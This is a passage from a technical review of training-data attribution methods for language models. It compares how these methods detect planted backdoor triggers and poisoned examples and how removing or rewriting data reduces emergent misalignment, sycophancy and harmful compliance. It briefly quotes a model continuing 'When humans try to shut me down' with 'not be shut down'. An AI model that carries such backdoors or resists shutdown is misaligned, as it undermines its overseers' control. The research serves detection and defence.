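Training the encoder brought most of the improvement. With ordinary averaging over each set, it raised the average correlation from 7.7 to 19.8, slightly above LoGra's, and weighted pooling raised it further to 26.2. Adding similar pooling to the untrained embedding or to LoGra helped only marginally. A comparison of 384 numbers can therefore predict retraining at least as well as one of 18,432 gradient coordinates if the encoder has learned from retraining results which features of a text to encode, so untrained similarity does not do poorly simply because it compares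 vectors.

The comparison favours AirRep because it was trained on nearly the same task as the test, while the gradient-based scores had no such training. The encoder had not seen the test examples, but its lead over LoGra on FLAN and Tulu was small.

AirRep's encoder is a separate model that reads only the text, so its success is also not evidence about the activations of the model under study. It gives the same ranking for every model. Sun and colleagues used an encoder trained on outcomes from the 0.5-billion-parameter model to predict the results of retraining Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, and it did about as well as the best gradient-based scores. Much of what the test measures therefore seems to be common to models of the same family. But AirRep could not explain why two models trained on the same data behave differently.

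The SafeRLHF results also show that a method can be better at finding examples of the same kind as the query but worse at predicting their effect. The top-ranked example had the query's safety label 90.6% of the time with the general embedding and 87.2% with AirRep, but AirRep's scores correlated much more strongly with the results of retraining.

Once trained, AirRep processes examples about 80 times as fast as LoGra. Sun and colleagues calculate that, even if it needs a new encoder trained for each task, AirRep requires less computation than a smaller version of LoGra when there are more than about 475,000 examples. They tested AirRep only on fine-tuning and did not check the effect of removing individual top-ranked examples.

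### RepT: activations joined to their gradients

RepT uses the activations of the model under study. It joins the last prompt token's activation h to the gradient g of the loss with respect to the activation at the first response token. Li and colleagues then take the cosine of the joined vectors:

$$\mathrm{RepT}(z,q)=\frac{h_z\cdot h_q+g_z\cdot g_q}{\sqrt{\lVert h_z\rVert^2+\lVert g_z\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\lVert h_q\rVert^2+\lVert g_q\rVert^2}}$$

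RepT thus adds the two similarities, whereas the dot product of parameter gradients in a layer multiplies activation similarity by error-signal similarity. The results can differ in sign when one similarity is positive and the other negative. If all four vectors have length 1, an activation similarity of 0.9 and a gradient similarity of −0.5 give a RepT score of 0.2, but a product would be negative and mark the example as harmful to the query. The formula doesn't rescale the two parts, so the longer vector has more weight.

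Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on mostly harmless data with a small number of planted examples, and tested whether the scores ranked the planted examples first. In the backdoor task, the planted prompts began with the trigger "TY" and their answers had an altered sentiment. In the other tasks, the planted examples gave harmful answers or replaced one fact with another. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for Llama 2 7B. The area is 1 if every planted example ranks above all the others.

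| Planted examples | Number planted | RepT | Best of six gradient-based scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 250 of 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Backdoor trigger | 250 of 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Silver's symbol given as Na | 100 of 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Canada replaced by Korea | 100 of 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The planted examples caused the behaviour as a group. Three models complied with at most 11% of harmful requests after training on clean data, and with at least 99% after training on the mixture. But Li and colleagues did not retrain without the examples that RepT ranked highest, so the test shows that RepT recognises the planted examples, but not that it ranks examples by their effect.

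The table also doesn't show how much the gradient contributes, because it includes no purely activation-based score. In an earlier study by the same researchers, RepSim alone did well with secret triggers. More relevant here, they report that activations and gradients together did better than either alone for harmful answers.

RepT does not have to store parameter gradients. On a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, it took 0.43 hours, while LESS took 140 hours. On a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA, the two took about the same time.

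### STRIDE: imitating training on subsets

Given enough retrained models, one could work backwards from their losses to a score for each training example. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, avoid the retraining by learning a small correction, called a steering operator, for each of many overlapping subsets of the training data. The model itself stays frozen. If o is its output for a text before conversion to probabilities and h its activation at a late layer, the output with operator k is

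$$\tilde o_k=o+B(h)\,a_k$$

B is a small network, shared by all the operators, that compresses the activation to 32 numbers in the standard setting. Each subset k has its own matrix a_k. Training adjusts B and the matrices to make each subset's texts more probable, keep predictions on other texts unchanged, and make the operators' effects behave like sums of contributions from individual examples.

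The method is closer to gradient-based scores than its name suggests. Suppose a_k starts at zero and takes one training step of size η on the texts z in its subset A_k, with B fixed and only the first of the three aims. To first order, the loss on the query q then changes by

$$\Delta L(q)\approx-\frac{\eta}{|A_k|}\sum_{z\in A_k}\big(B(h_z)\cdot B(h_q)\big)\,(d_z\cdot d_q)$$

where d is the error signal at the output. This is the last layer's gradient dot product with compressed activations, summed over the subset. STRIDE therefore retains both activation similarity and the model's errors, without computing gradients for the model's own parameters.

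To score examples for a query, STRIDE applies every operator in turn and records how much each lowers the query's loss. It then looks for scores w that explain these reductions y:

$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\lVert y-Mw\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The matrix M records which examples belong to which subsets. The second term penalises the total size of the scores, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, so STRIDE can score more examples than it has operators. Suppose there are four subsets and six documents, each document belongs to a different pair of subsets, and only the operators for subsets 1 and 3 lower the loss, by the same amount. Many combinations of positive and negative scores fit these four measurements, but in the one with the smallest total size, only the document in both subsets 1 and 3 has a nonzero score.

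This works only if few examples are influential. Finding 50 influential examples among 11.4 million takes roughly 617 subsets by the paper's estimate, and its largest setting has 1,000. STRIDE typically gave non-zero scores to about 55 examples per query in pretraining, but to about 33,000, a third of the dataset, after fine-tuning on FLAN. The same estimate would require some 36,000 subsets for that many examples, so the mathematical guarantee does not cover this case.

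Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on small language models that they pretrained themselves, using 256 subsets, each containing about 30% of the data. The table again shows linear datamodeling scores multiplied by 100.

| Score | 286M parameters | 537M | 897M | 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer activations | 6.9 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| General text embedding | 10.1 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| LoGra | 11.3 | 12.7 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
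| AirRep | 14.1 | 15.9 | 14.4 | not feasible |
| STRIDE | 15.8 | 17.9 | 16.0 | 16.7 |

STRIDE did best. On the largest model it took 9.9 hours, compared with an estimated 116 for AirRep. The general embedding came close to LoGra on the smaller models and did better on the largest, so the wide gap between untrained similarity and gradients on instruction data does not appear in pretraining. AirRep needed a new encoder for this task because the released one, trained on fine-tuning runs, scored only 11.1 on the smallest model, barely more than the untrained embedding.

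For fine-tuning, STRIDE did better than AirRep on Alpaca and Tulu, and worse on FLAN and SafeRLHF. This comparison is less reliable because its figures for the earlier methods are identical to those Sun and colleagues published, and the two papers may have used different retrained models. STRIDE's result on SafeRLHF uses only five subsets. The comparison also uses the smaller version of LoGra, and the larger one scores slightly higher than STRIDE on FLAN.

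It is also unclear how closely the operators imitate retraining. Dagli and colleagues write in one place that they fit the operators to actual retraining responses, and in another that fitting them requires no retrained models. Their formulas include only the frozen model and the training texts, so an operator represents a limited form of further training on a subset.

Unlike scores that depend on the model, the AirRep text encoder matches text whether or not the model has learned from it. In a test with leaked exam questions, Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on web text with 100 copies each of up to 68 problems from the MATH benchmark. The models solved 82 to 90% of the leaked problems, but only about 10% of the others. The released AirRep encoder found the training copy for 90% of the leaked problems that a model had memorised and for 94% of those it had not.

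LoGra found 62% of the copies and STRIDE found 33%, counting a copy as found if its score was among the 100 highest or 100 lowest. This rule favors STRIDE because its lowest scores are all exactly zero. Together they found 74%, so each found copies that the other missed.

Other checks of STRIDE's top-ranked texts are inconclusive. A tail-patch test, which takes one more training step on the texts, gave similar results for random texts. By the paper's formula, most of the differences favour the random texts, although Dagli and colleagues interpret the sign the other way. In one example, OLMo 2 7B continued "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with "not be shut down", and the top-ranked text advised federal contractors on government shutdowns, which looks like a match on vocabulary. Dagli and colleagues tested removing top-ranked examples and retraining only on small image and tabular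 models.

### How the order changes with the task

*DATE-LM* compares methods on practical tasks instead of using the linear datamodeling score, which would require hundreds of retrained models. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The selection column gives the average accuracy on three benchmarks after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples chosen from 200,000. The columns for toxic examples give the area under the precision-recall curve, and the last column gives the share of relevant examples that appear in the top 50.

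| Method | Selection | Toxic examples | Toxic examples, with refusals added | Altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 61.8% | – | – | – |
| BM25 | 60.7% | – | – | 0.31 |
| RepSim | 62.1% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Gradient dot product | – | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gradient cosine | 60.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| LESS | 61.2% | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Wildguard, a safety classifier | – | 0.83 | 0.82 | – |

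For selecting fine-tuning data, neither gradient-based score beat random choice on average, although each required about eleven times as much computation. The differences are small, and three random selections differed by up to 1.5 points on a single benchmark. In a similar test on pretraining data, BM25, RepSim and the gradient cosine gave average accuracies of 50.2 or 50.3%, compared with 49.8% for random choice. Selecting texts with a classifier that rates their educational value, which is not an attribution method, gave 50.6%.

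Gradient-based scores sometimes do better at selection. Sun and colleagues found that on FLAN, these scores chose better data than a general embedding or word overlap did. In a similar test by Dagli and colleagues, however, word overlap, LESS, LoGra, AirRep and STRIDE all scored within half a point of one another and well above random selection.

RepSim found toxic examples almost perfectly until *DATE-LM* added refusals of similar requests to the harmless data. Wildguard's result then hardly changed, but every attribution score did worse because many refusals ranked alongside the toxic answers. Both gradient-based and activation-based scores therefore had difficulty separating harmful answers from refusals when the requests were similar.

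For facts, the ranking of the scores depends on whether the query and the training text use the same words. On an earlier benchmark, BM25 found 87% of the relevant texts for the 8-billion-parameter model, RepSim 37% and the gradient cosine 26%. *DATE-LM* makes word matching less useful by replacing entities in the training data, for example stating that the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. The model then wrongly answers "Canada" to other questions about Italy, and a good score should find the altered examples.

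RepSim and the gradient cosine were equally good at this for the 8-billion-parameter model, but removing the examples they found had different effects. Before removal, the model always gave the false answer to the queries in this test. After the ten highest-ranked examples per entity were removed and the model was retrained, it gave the false answer 20% of the time when the examples came from RepSim's ranking and 1% of the time when they came from the gradient cosine's. The gap was smaller for Llama 3.2 1B, at 28% and 10%, and almost absent for Pythia 1B. The test did not include random removal for comparison, so part of each fall from 100% may be due to the new training run.

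The toxicity results show the same pattern but are noisier. RepSim was much better than LESS at finding toxic examples for Llama 3.1 8B, yet removing RepSim's top 30 examples left a model that gave fully harmful answers to 29% of ToxicChat requests, compared with 23% when LESS's top 30 were removed. A model trained without any of the toxic examples gave such answers to 32%, so the six-point difference could easily be chance.

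## Removing training data to change a model's behaviour

A developer can try to reduce an unwanted behaviour by ranking training examples by their attribution scores for it, removing the top ones and retraining the model. If the score works, the behaviour becomes rarer than it would after removing the same number of random examples. In 2026 tests, activation-based scores often did at least as well as influence functions and other gradient-based scores, with roughly a tenth of the computation. Some behaviours hardly changed, whichever score was used.

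### Narrow harmful data

Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data makes a model behave badly in general, is a convenient test case because researchers know its source. Kowal and colleagues ranked the examples in their four half-misaligned datasets by how much they contributed to a trait, removed examples from the top or bottom of the ranking, and fine-tuned again on the rest. A language model then graded the new model's answers for the trait.

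Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the trait score in every setting, and training on those examples alone raised it. Training on only the top 10 to 20% could make a model more evil than training on the complete dataset. For insecure code, the evil score was about 1% with the complete dataset and about 10% with the selected subset. Part of this increase probably comes from leaving out benign examples, which make up half of the complete dataset but may be almost absent from the top of the ranking. Training on random samples of the misaligned half would show how much the ranking itself adds.

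The order of the methods depended on the model and the trait:

| Model and trait | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, evil | Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The projection scores beat the influence function on opinions and medical advice, but the vector filter failed on mathematics. |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | Concept Influence and the projection difference beat the influence function on all four datasets. The projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. |
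| Llama 3.1 8B, both traits | The scores that use a concept vector beat the influence function. Insecure code caused no misalignment in this model. |

The vector filter's failure on mathematics makes sense, because right and wrong solutions to a school problem are both neutral in tone, and a wrong total has little in common with the answers that define the vector for evil. The projection difference should work better, because it subtracts the model's own answer to the same problem. Kowal and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it does. They call it less reliable than the influence-based scores on distant datasets such as the mathematics one, but they also cite mathematics as a case where it can perform strongly while the vector filter fails.

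For sycophancy, they suggest that the subtraction helps because the model was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning, with a score of about 5%.

In their summary for FAR.AI, Kowal and colleagues recommend gradient-based scores when the fine-tuning data are far from the domain of the test questions, and projection scores when the two are close. The evidence for using gradients on distant data is thin, because it comes mainly from one trait in one model, and the influence function did worse than the vector-based scores on Llama. Concept Influence, the most reliable method overall, uses a concept vector as well as gradients, so its success can't be credited to gradients alone.

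The two gradient-based methods also had an advantage, because their queries came from the fine-tuned model's answers to the same questions later used as the test.

### Recognising bad examples and predicting their effect

A score can be good at identifying bad examples but not at identifying the ones that do the most harm. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chat examples. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest, retrained the model, and collected 100 answers to each of eight test questions.

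| Method of choosing the 6,000 examples | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence function | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Linear probe on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| True source labels | 100% | 0% |

EK-FAC removed 191 more of the bad examples than the activation shift did, yet it left twice as much misalignment. With 800 answers per model, random variation in the answers alone is unlikely to produce a gap of six percentage points, but variation between training runs might. Rosser and Lee report one figure per method and no spread across seeds. If the gap is real, EK-FAC either left the more harmful financial examples in the data or removed the chat examples that did most to counteract them.

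*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) tested whether harmful examples differ in their effect. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, with no good advice mixed in, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. They repeated each filtering experiment with four seeds and three data orders.

Removing a random fifth of the data hardly changed this rate. Removing the fifth that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered it to about 40%, and removing the lowest-ranked fifth raised it to almost 55%. A model can become worse when it sees less bad advice because some of that advice was mild, and removing the mild answers makes the remaining data more extreme. One of the lowest-ranked answers recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. One of the highest-ranked suggests explaining a career gap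 with an invented story about undercover work for an intelligence agency.

The ranking was also informative between these extremes. Models trained on only the most influential tenth of the data had a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than models trained on a random tenth, and those trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. Neither the length of an example nor the model's loss on it predicted its effect well. Part of the difference arises because some examples teach the narrow task better than others. Training on only the least influential fifth also reduced bad answers about careers from about 95% to slightly under 80%.

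For comparison, Paulo and colleagues used the safety classifier WildGuard to rank the same examples by harmfulness. Removing the fifth ranked most harmful had no significant effect, and removing the fifth ranked least harmful raised misalignment only to about 47%. Two further datasets, with bad advice about cars and education, gave similar results. On those datasets, a simple gradient cosine did nearly as well as EK-FAC, so using the Hessian helped little.

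WildGuard had a harder task than usual in this test because every example was bad, so the researchers also trained a model on an even mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one with a probability of 0.9998, and EK-FAC did so with a probability of 0.9171. Yet removing the fifth of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's top fifth, and about 4% of EK-FAC's selection was good advice.

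This is a small advantage. The paper describes the two filters as equally effective in one place and the comparison as favouring EK-FAC in another. When the researchers trained on only the fifth of the data that each method ranked safest, neither model became misaligned. The result shows that a method can recognise bad examples almost perfectly without making the best choice among them, but not that EK-FAC is a much better filter.

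A content-based method can win in one study and lose narrowly in another because the studies remove different amounts of data. If half the data are bad and a developer removes a fifth of the total, even a perfect classifier leaves 60% of the bad examples, so it matters which ones are removed. If the developer removes half the data, a perfect classifier removes every bad example and no ranking can do better. Rosser and Lee's judge was close to the second case.

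A content classifier also ranks examples the same way for every model, even though their influence differs between models. On the car advice dataset, gradient-based scores from different models mostly had rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds of the same model. On the other two datasets, some correlations were negative. Filtering generally worked best when Paulo and colleagues used scores from the same model they then retrained. They did not test activation-based scores, which also depend on the model, so it is unclear whether those scores could rank examples within a uniformly bad dataset.

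### Ordinary post-training data

Developers usually do not know in advance which part of a dataset is bad. Xiao and Aranguri at Goodfire studied a behaviour that nobody had planted. After preference training, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. The researchers removed up to 30,000 of the about 378,000 response pairs in the training set, retrained the model, and tested it on 120 real user requests, with 100 responses to each.

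With all 30,000 pairs removed, the activation-based ranking reduced harmful responses by 63%, more than a version of LESS or a language-model judge did. But at the smallest removal size, LESS and the judge both reduced them more. The activation-based ranking therefore seems better at finding many relevant pairs than at putting the most important ones first.

Xiao and Aranguri used a compressed gradient-based score for comparison. Following the original LESS procedure, they trained a small set of added parameters on a random 5% of the data and reduced each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They defined the behaviour with the same 150 prompts for both scores, which makes the comparison fairer. An influence function with a Hessian might have done better or worse.

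Many of the top-ranked pairs rewarded compliance over refusal and looked mislabelled. Swapping the labels of the top 30,000 pairs instead of deleting them reduced the behaviour by 78%. At the start of preference training, swapping a pair's labels exactly reverses its gradient, so the swap replaces the pair's original effect with the opposite one. Swapping also slightly lowered the model's mathematics score, which deletion did not. Both methods made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

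The ranking could also identify faulty sources. Twenty models had generated the responses, and removing every pair that involved any of the four most suspect models reduced the behaviour by 84%. This is not directly comparable with the 63%, because it removes far more data: about 37% of the pairs if all twenty models had contributed equally, compared with 8% for the top 30,000. Each ranking method identified a different set of four models.

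In a second test on ordinary data, Kowal and colleagues used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following benchmark from 38 to 67, but raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. They then trained on only the examples that each method ranked as safest. The vector filter, the simplest method in the comparison, produced the best model, which used 5% of the data and reached the same benchmark score of 67 with an evil score of 0.8.

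This result is useful to anyone who wants a smaller and cleaner dataset, but the evil scores are all very low and rise with the amount of training data. Some of the improvement may come from training on less data, regardless of which examples remain. A comparison with a random 5% would separate this effect from the effect of selecting particular examples. Concept Influence and the influence function differed little. The influence function did slightly better at very small fractions, within the margin of error, and Concept Influence did better above 10%.

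Activation similarity should work best when the unwanted behaviour resembles the training data that likely caused it, as it did in both tests. Toxic conversations resemble toxic answers, and accepting a dubious request in training resembles complying with one later.

### Behaviours that removal did not change

Rosser and Lee applied the same methods to seven behaviours that OLMo 3 7B shows after ordinary fine-tuning, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. To save compute, they fine-tuned on a sample of 25,000 documents, 1% of the original dataset. They then removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of documents for each behaviour, retrained, and scored answers to 100 questions.

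No method reliably worked better than removing documents at random, except for refusal. Removing the 2,500 highest-ranked documents did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid, even though only about 50 documents (0.2%) combine the word "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Deleting every bold marker from the training data also did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

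A linear probe seemed to find the training data behind the model's references to ethical theories, but this result came from general damage to the model. The retrained model had failed to become a proper assistant, and it scored like the model from before fine-tuning on all the other behaviours too.

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these habits through weak signals spread over all the data, in which case no small set of documents is responsible. Alternatively, the model may already have the habits as part of one or more assistant personas formed in earlier training. Almost any fine-tuning on chat data would then bring out the persona and its habits.

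Both explanations fit the finding that training on only coding problems, or only reasoning problems, also produced most of the habits. The researchers lean towards the persona explanation. An earlier stage of OLMo 3's training, before fine-tuning, already includes instructions and worked reasoning. When the researchers made the model from that stage begin its reasoning with "Okay,", its behaviour moved towards the fine-tuned model's, and for some habits the difference disappeared.

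They also fine-tuned a version of the model from before that intermediate stage. Removal was somewhat more effective there, particularly for validating feelings, as one would expect if the intermediate stage had formed the persona. But the persona does not explain why removal failed to reduce validating feelings in the main experiment, since fine-tuning itself seemed to have taught that behaviour.

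The results for refusal were different throughout. Training on code alone did not produce refusal, but adding back the quarter of documents ranked highest by the probe or the judge did. These two methods were also best at finding documents whose removal reduced refusal. Goodfire's result, the clearest success on ordinary data, also concerns refusing and complying. Removal may work for this behaviour because the examples that teach it are few and distinct from the rest of the data.

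A negative result from this small experiment is limited evidence, because a modest effect of removal would be hard to see with 100 questions per behaviour. Rosser and Lee's fine-tuned model also gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version.

### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

Deleting an influential example may also have little effect because deletion is a weak intervention that removes only what the example's current response teaches. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares deleting examples with replacing their responses, in models learning to decline unanswerable questions. It uses EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data and selects the 2.5% at each end. Examples at one end should strengthen the behaviour ("helpful") and those at the other should weaken it ("harmful").

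Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Trying more weights did not reveal a regular relationship between weight and effect. Rewriting the responses so that they declined to answer worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model declined.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
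|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting the same number of examples had a larger effect when they were selected using the influence function, so the score helps identify which examples to rewrite. However, its prediction about reweighting the original examples was wrong.

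The gradient factors into an activation part and an error part, which suggests why the two results can both hold. Rewriting the response replaces the error signal but leaves the activations for the prompt unchanged. If the model encodes a prompt much as it encodes the queries, training on a new response to that prompt can have a large effect even when training on the old one had little effect.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports two further results that fit this account. The influence of most "harmful" examples changed sign when the researchers recalculated it with the new response. Choosing examples by the size of their influence, regardless of sign, also worked well for rewriting.

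The study also selected examples by activations alone, based on how strongly the activations projected onto a direction that represents unanswerable questions. When the new responses answered questions that the model should decline, this selection worked about as well as the influence function, although in OLMo 2 1B its effect faded later in training. When the new responses declined to answer, it had little effect, probably because many of the selected examples already declined and rewriting them changed almost nothing. The vector filter has the same weakness.

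A test on refusing harmful requests showed the same contrast. On one benchmark of harmful requests, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.792 with the original data. Deleting either the "helpful" or the "harmful" examples lowered the score to 0.784. Rewriting the "helpful" ones raised it to 0.880, while rewriting random ones left it at 0.795. Rewriting the "helpful" examples also made the model refuse too often, and its score fell from 0.516 to 0.252 on a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

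Deletion had clearer effects in the experiments on bad advice, but those experiments removed at least a fifth of a narrow dataset. The deletion here removed a fortieth of a broad dataset, and many of the remaining examples could have taught the model the same behaviour.

### What the scores cost

Two of the studies timed both families of scores on the same data:

| Study | Data | Activation-based | Gradient-based |
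|---|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues | 1,000 examples | 57 s (vector filter), 142 s (projection difference) | 1,161 s (influence function), 1,170 s (Concept Influence) |
| Xiao and Aranguri | 378,000 pairs | 12 GPU-hours, about $30 | 128 GPU-hours (LESS), about $320 |

Computing the gradient-based scores took about 1.2 seconds per example in both studies. At the rates in the first row, ranking a million examples would take 16 hours with the vector filter and 13 days with the influence function.

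Kowal and colleagues' figures exclude the preparation of the inverse Hessian, so they understate the computation the gradient-based methods need. Xiao and Aranguri's comparison excludes the construction of the behaviour vector. To find the 150 prompts used to build it, they had a language model grade 3.2 million responses. LESS needed the same prompts, but the judge that ranked the training pairs, which cost about $500, did not.

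The comparison also depends on the number of behaviours. In Rosser and Lee's study, EK-FAC took about two hours on eight GPUs. Most of that time was spent estimating the Hessian, which can be reused for any number of behaviours. A language-model judge has to reread the whole dataset for each behaviour, and it was the most expensive method in their study once they had covered several. Retraining was more expensive than computing any of the scores. A developer who plans to check every ranking by retraining therefore saves less by choosing a fast score than it appears from the table.

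### Choosing a method

Before removing data, it makes sense to check whether removal could work. If the starting model already shows the behaviour when given a suitable prompt, or if training on unrelated data such as code also produces it, no ranking is likely to identify a small set of examples that cause it. Rewriting responses or adding new ones is then more promising than deletion, though even editing the data failed to change the model's use of bold text.

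A content classifier or a language-model judge is the natural starting point if a reader could recognise the bad examples. Filtering this way requires no access to the model, and it removed the problem completely in Rosser and Lee's mixture. Activation-based scores suit large datasets in which the training examples resemble the unwanted behaviour, as with toxic conversations or compliance with dubious requests. Scores computed from only the starting model can also flag a problem before any fine-tuning.

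The case for gradient-based measures is strongest when the link between data and behaviour is not visible in the content of the examples, as when training on wrong arithmetic makes a model evil, or when all the examples are bad and the developer can remove only some of them. Because results for influence functions are mixed, it would be sensible to compute a fast activation-based score as well and use a small retraining experiment to choose between them. If the behaviour is a general trait, a concept vector is probably a better query than a single answer, whether or not the measure uses gradients.

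Any data-removal experiment needs a control that removes the same number of examples at random. In Rosser and Lee's mixture, random removal alone lowered misalignment from 18.7% to 13.9%, so most of EK-FAC's apparent reduction would have happened anyway. The experiment also needs several seeds, because methods often differ by only a few points. Paulo and colleagues used twelve runs per filter to measure a five-point drop.

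The comparison should also include a content classifier. Without one, we can't tell whether attribution scores identify anything that reading the examples would have missed. The questions used to define the behaviour should differ from those used to test the retrained model. Paulo and colleagues checked whether this mattered by computing influence from only half of their test questions, and the results hardly changed.

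Finally, the retrained model should still be able to perform ordinary tasks. The model that stopped mentioning ethical theories did so because it had never become an assistant, but a test of the target behaviour alone would have counted it as a success. Removing data also shortens training, which can weaken a behaviour by itself. Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant, and found almost no difference.
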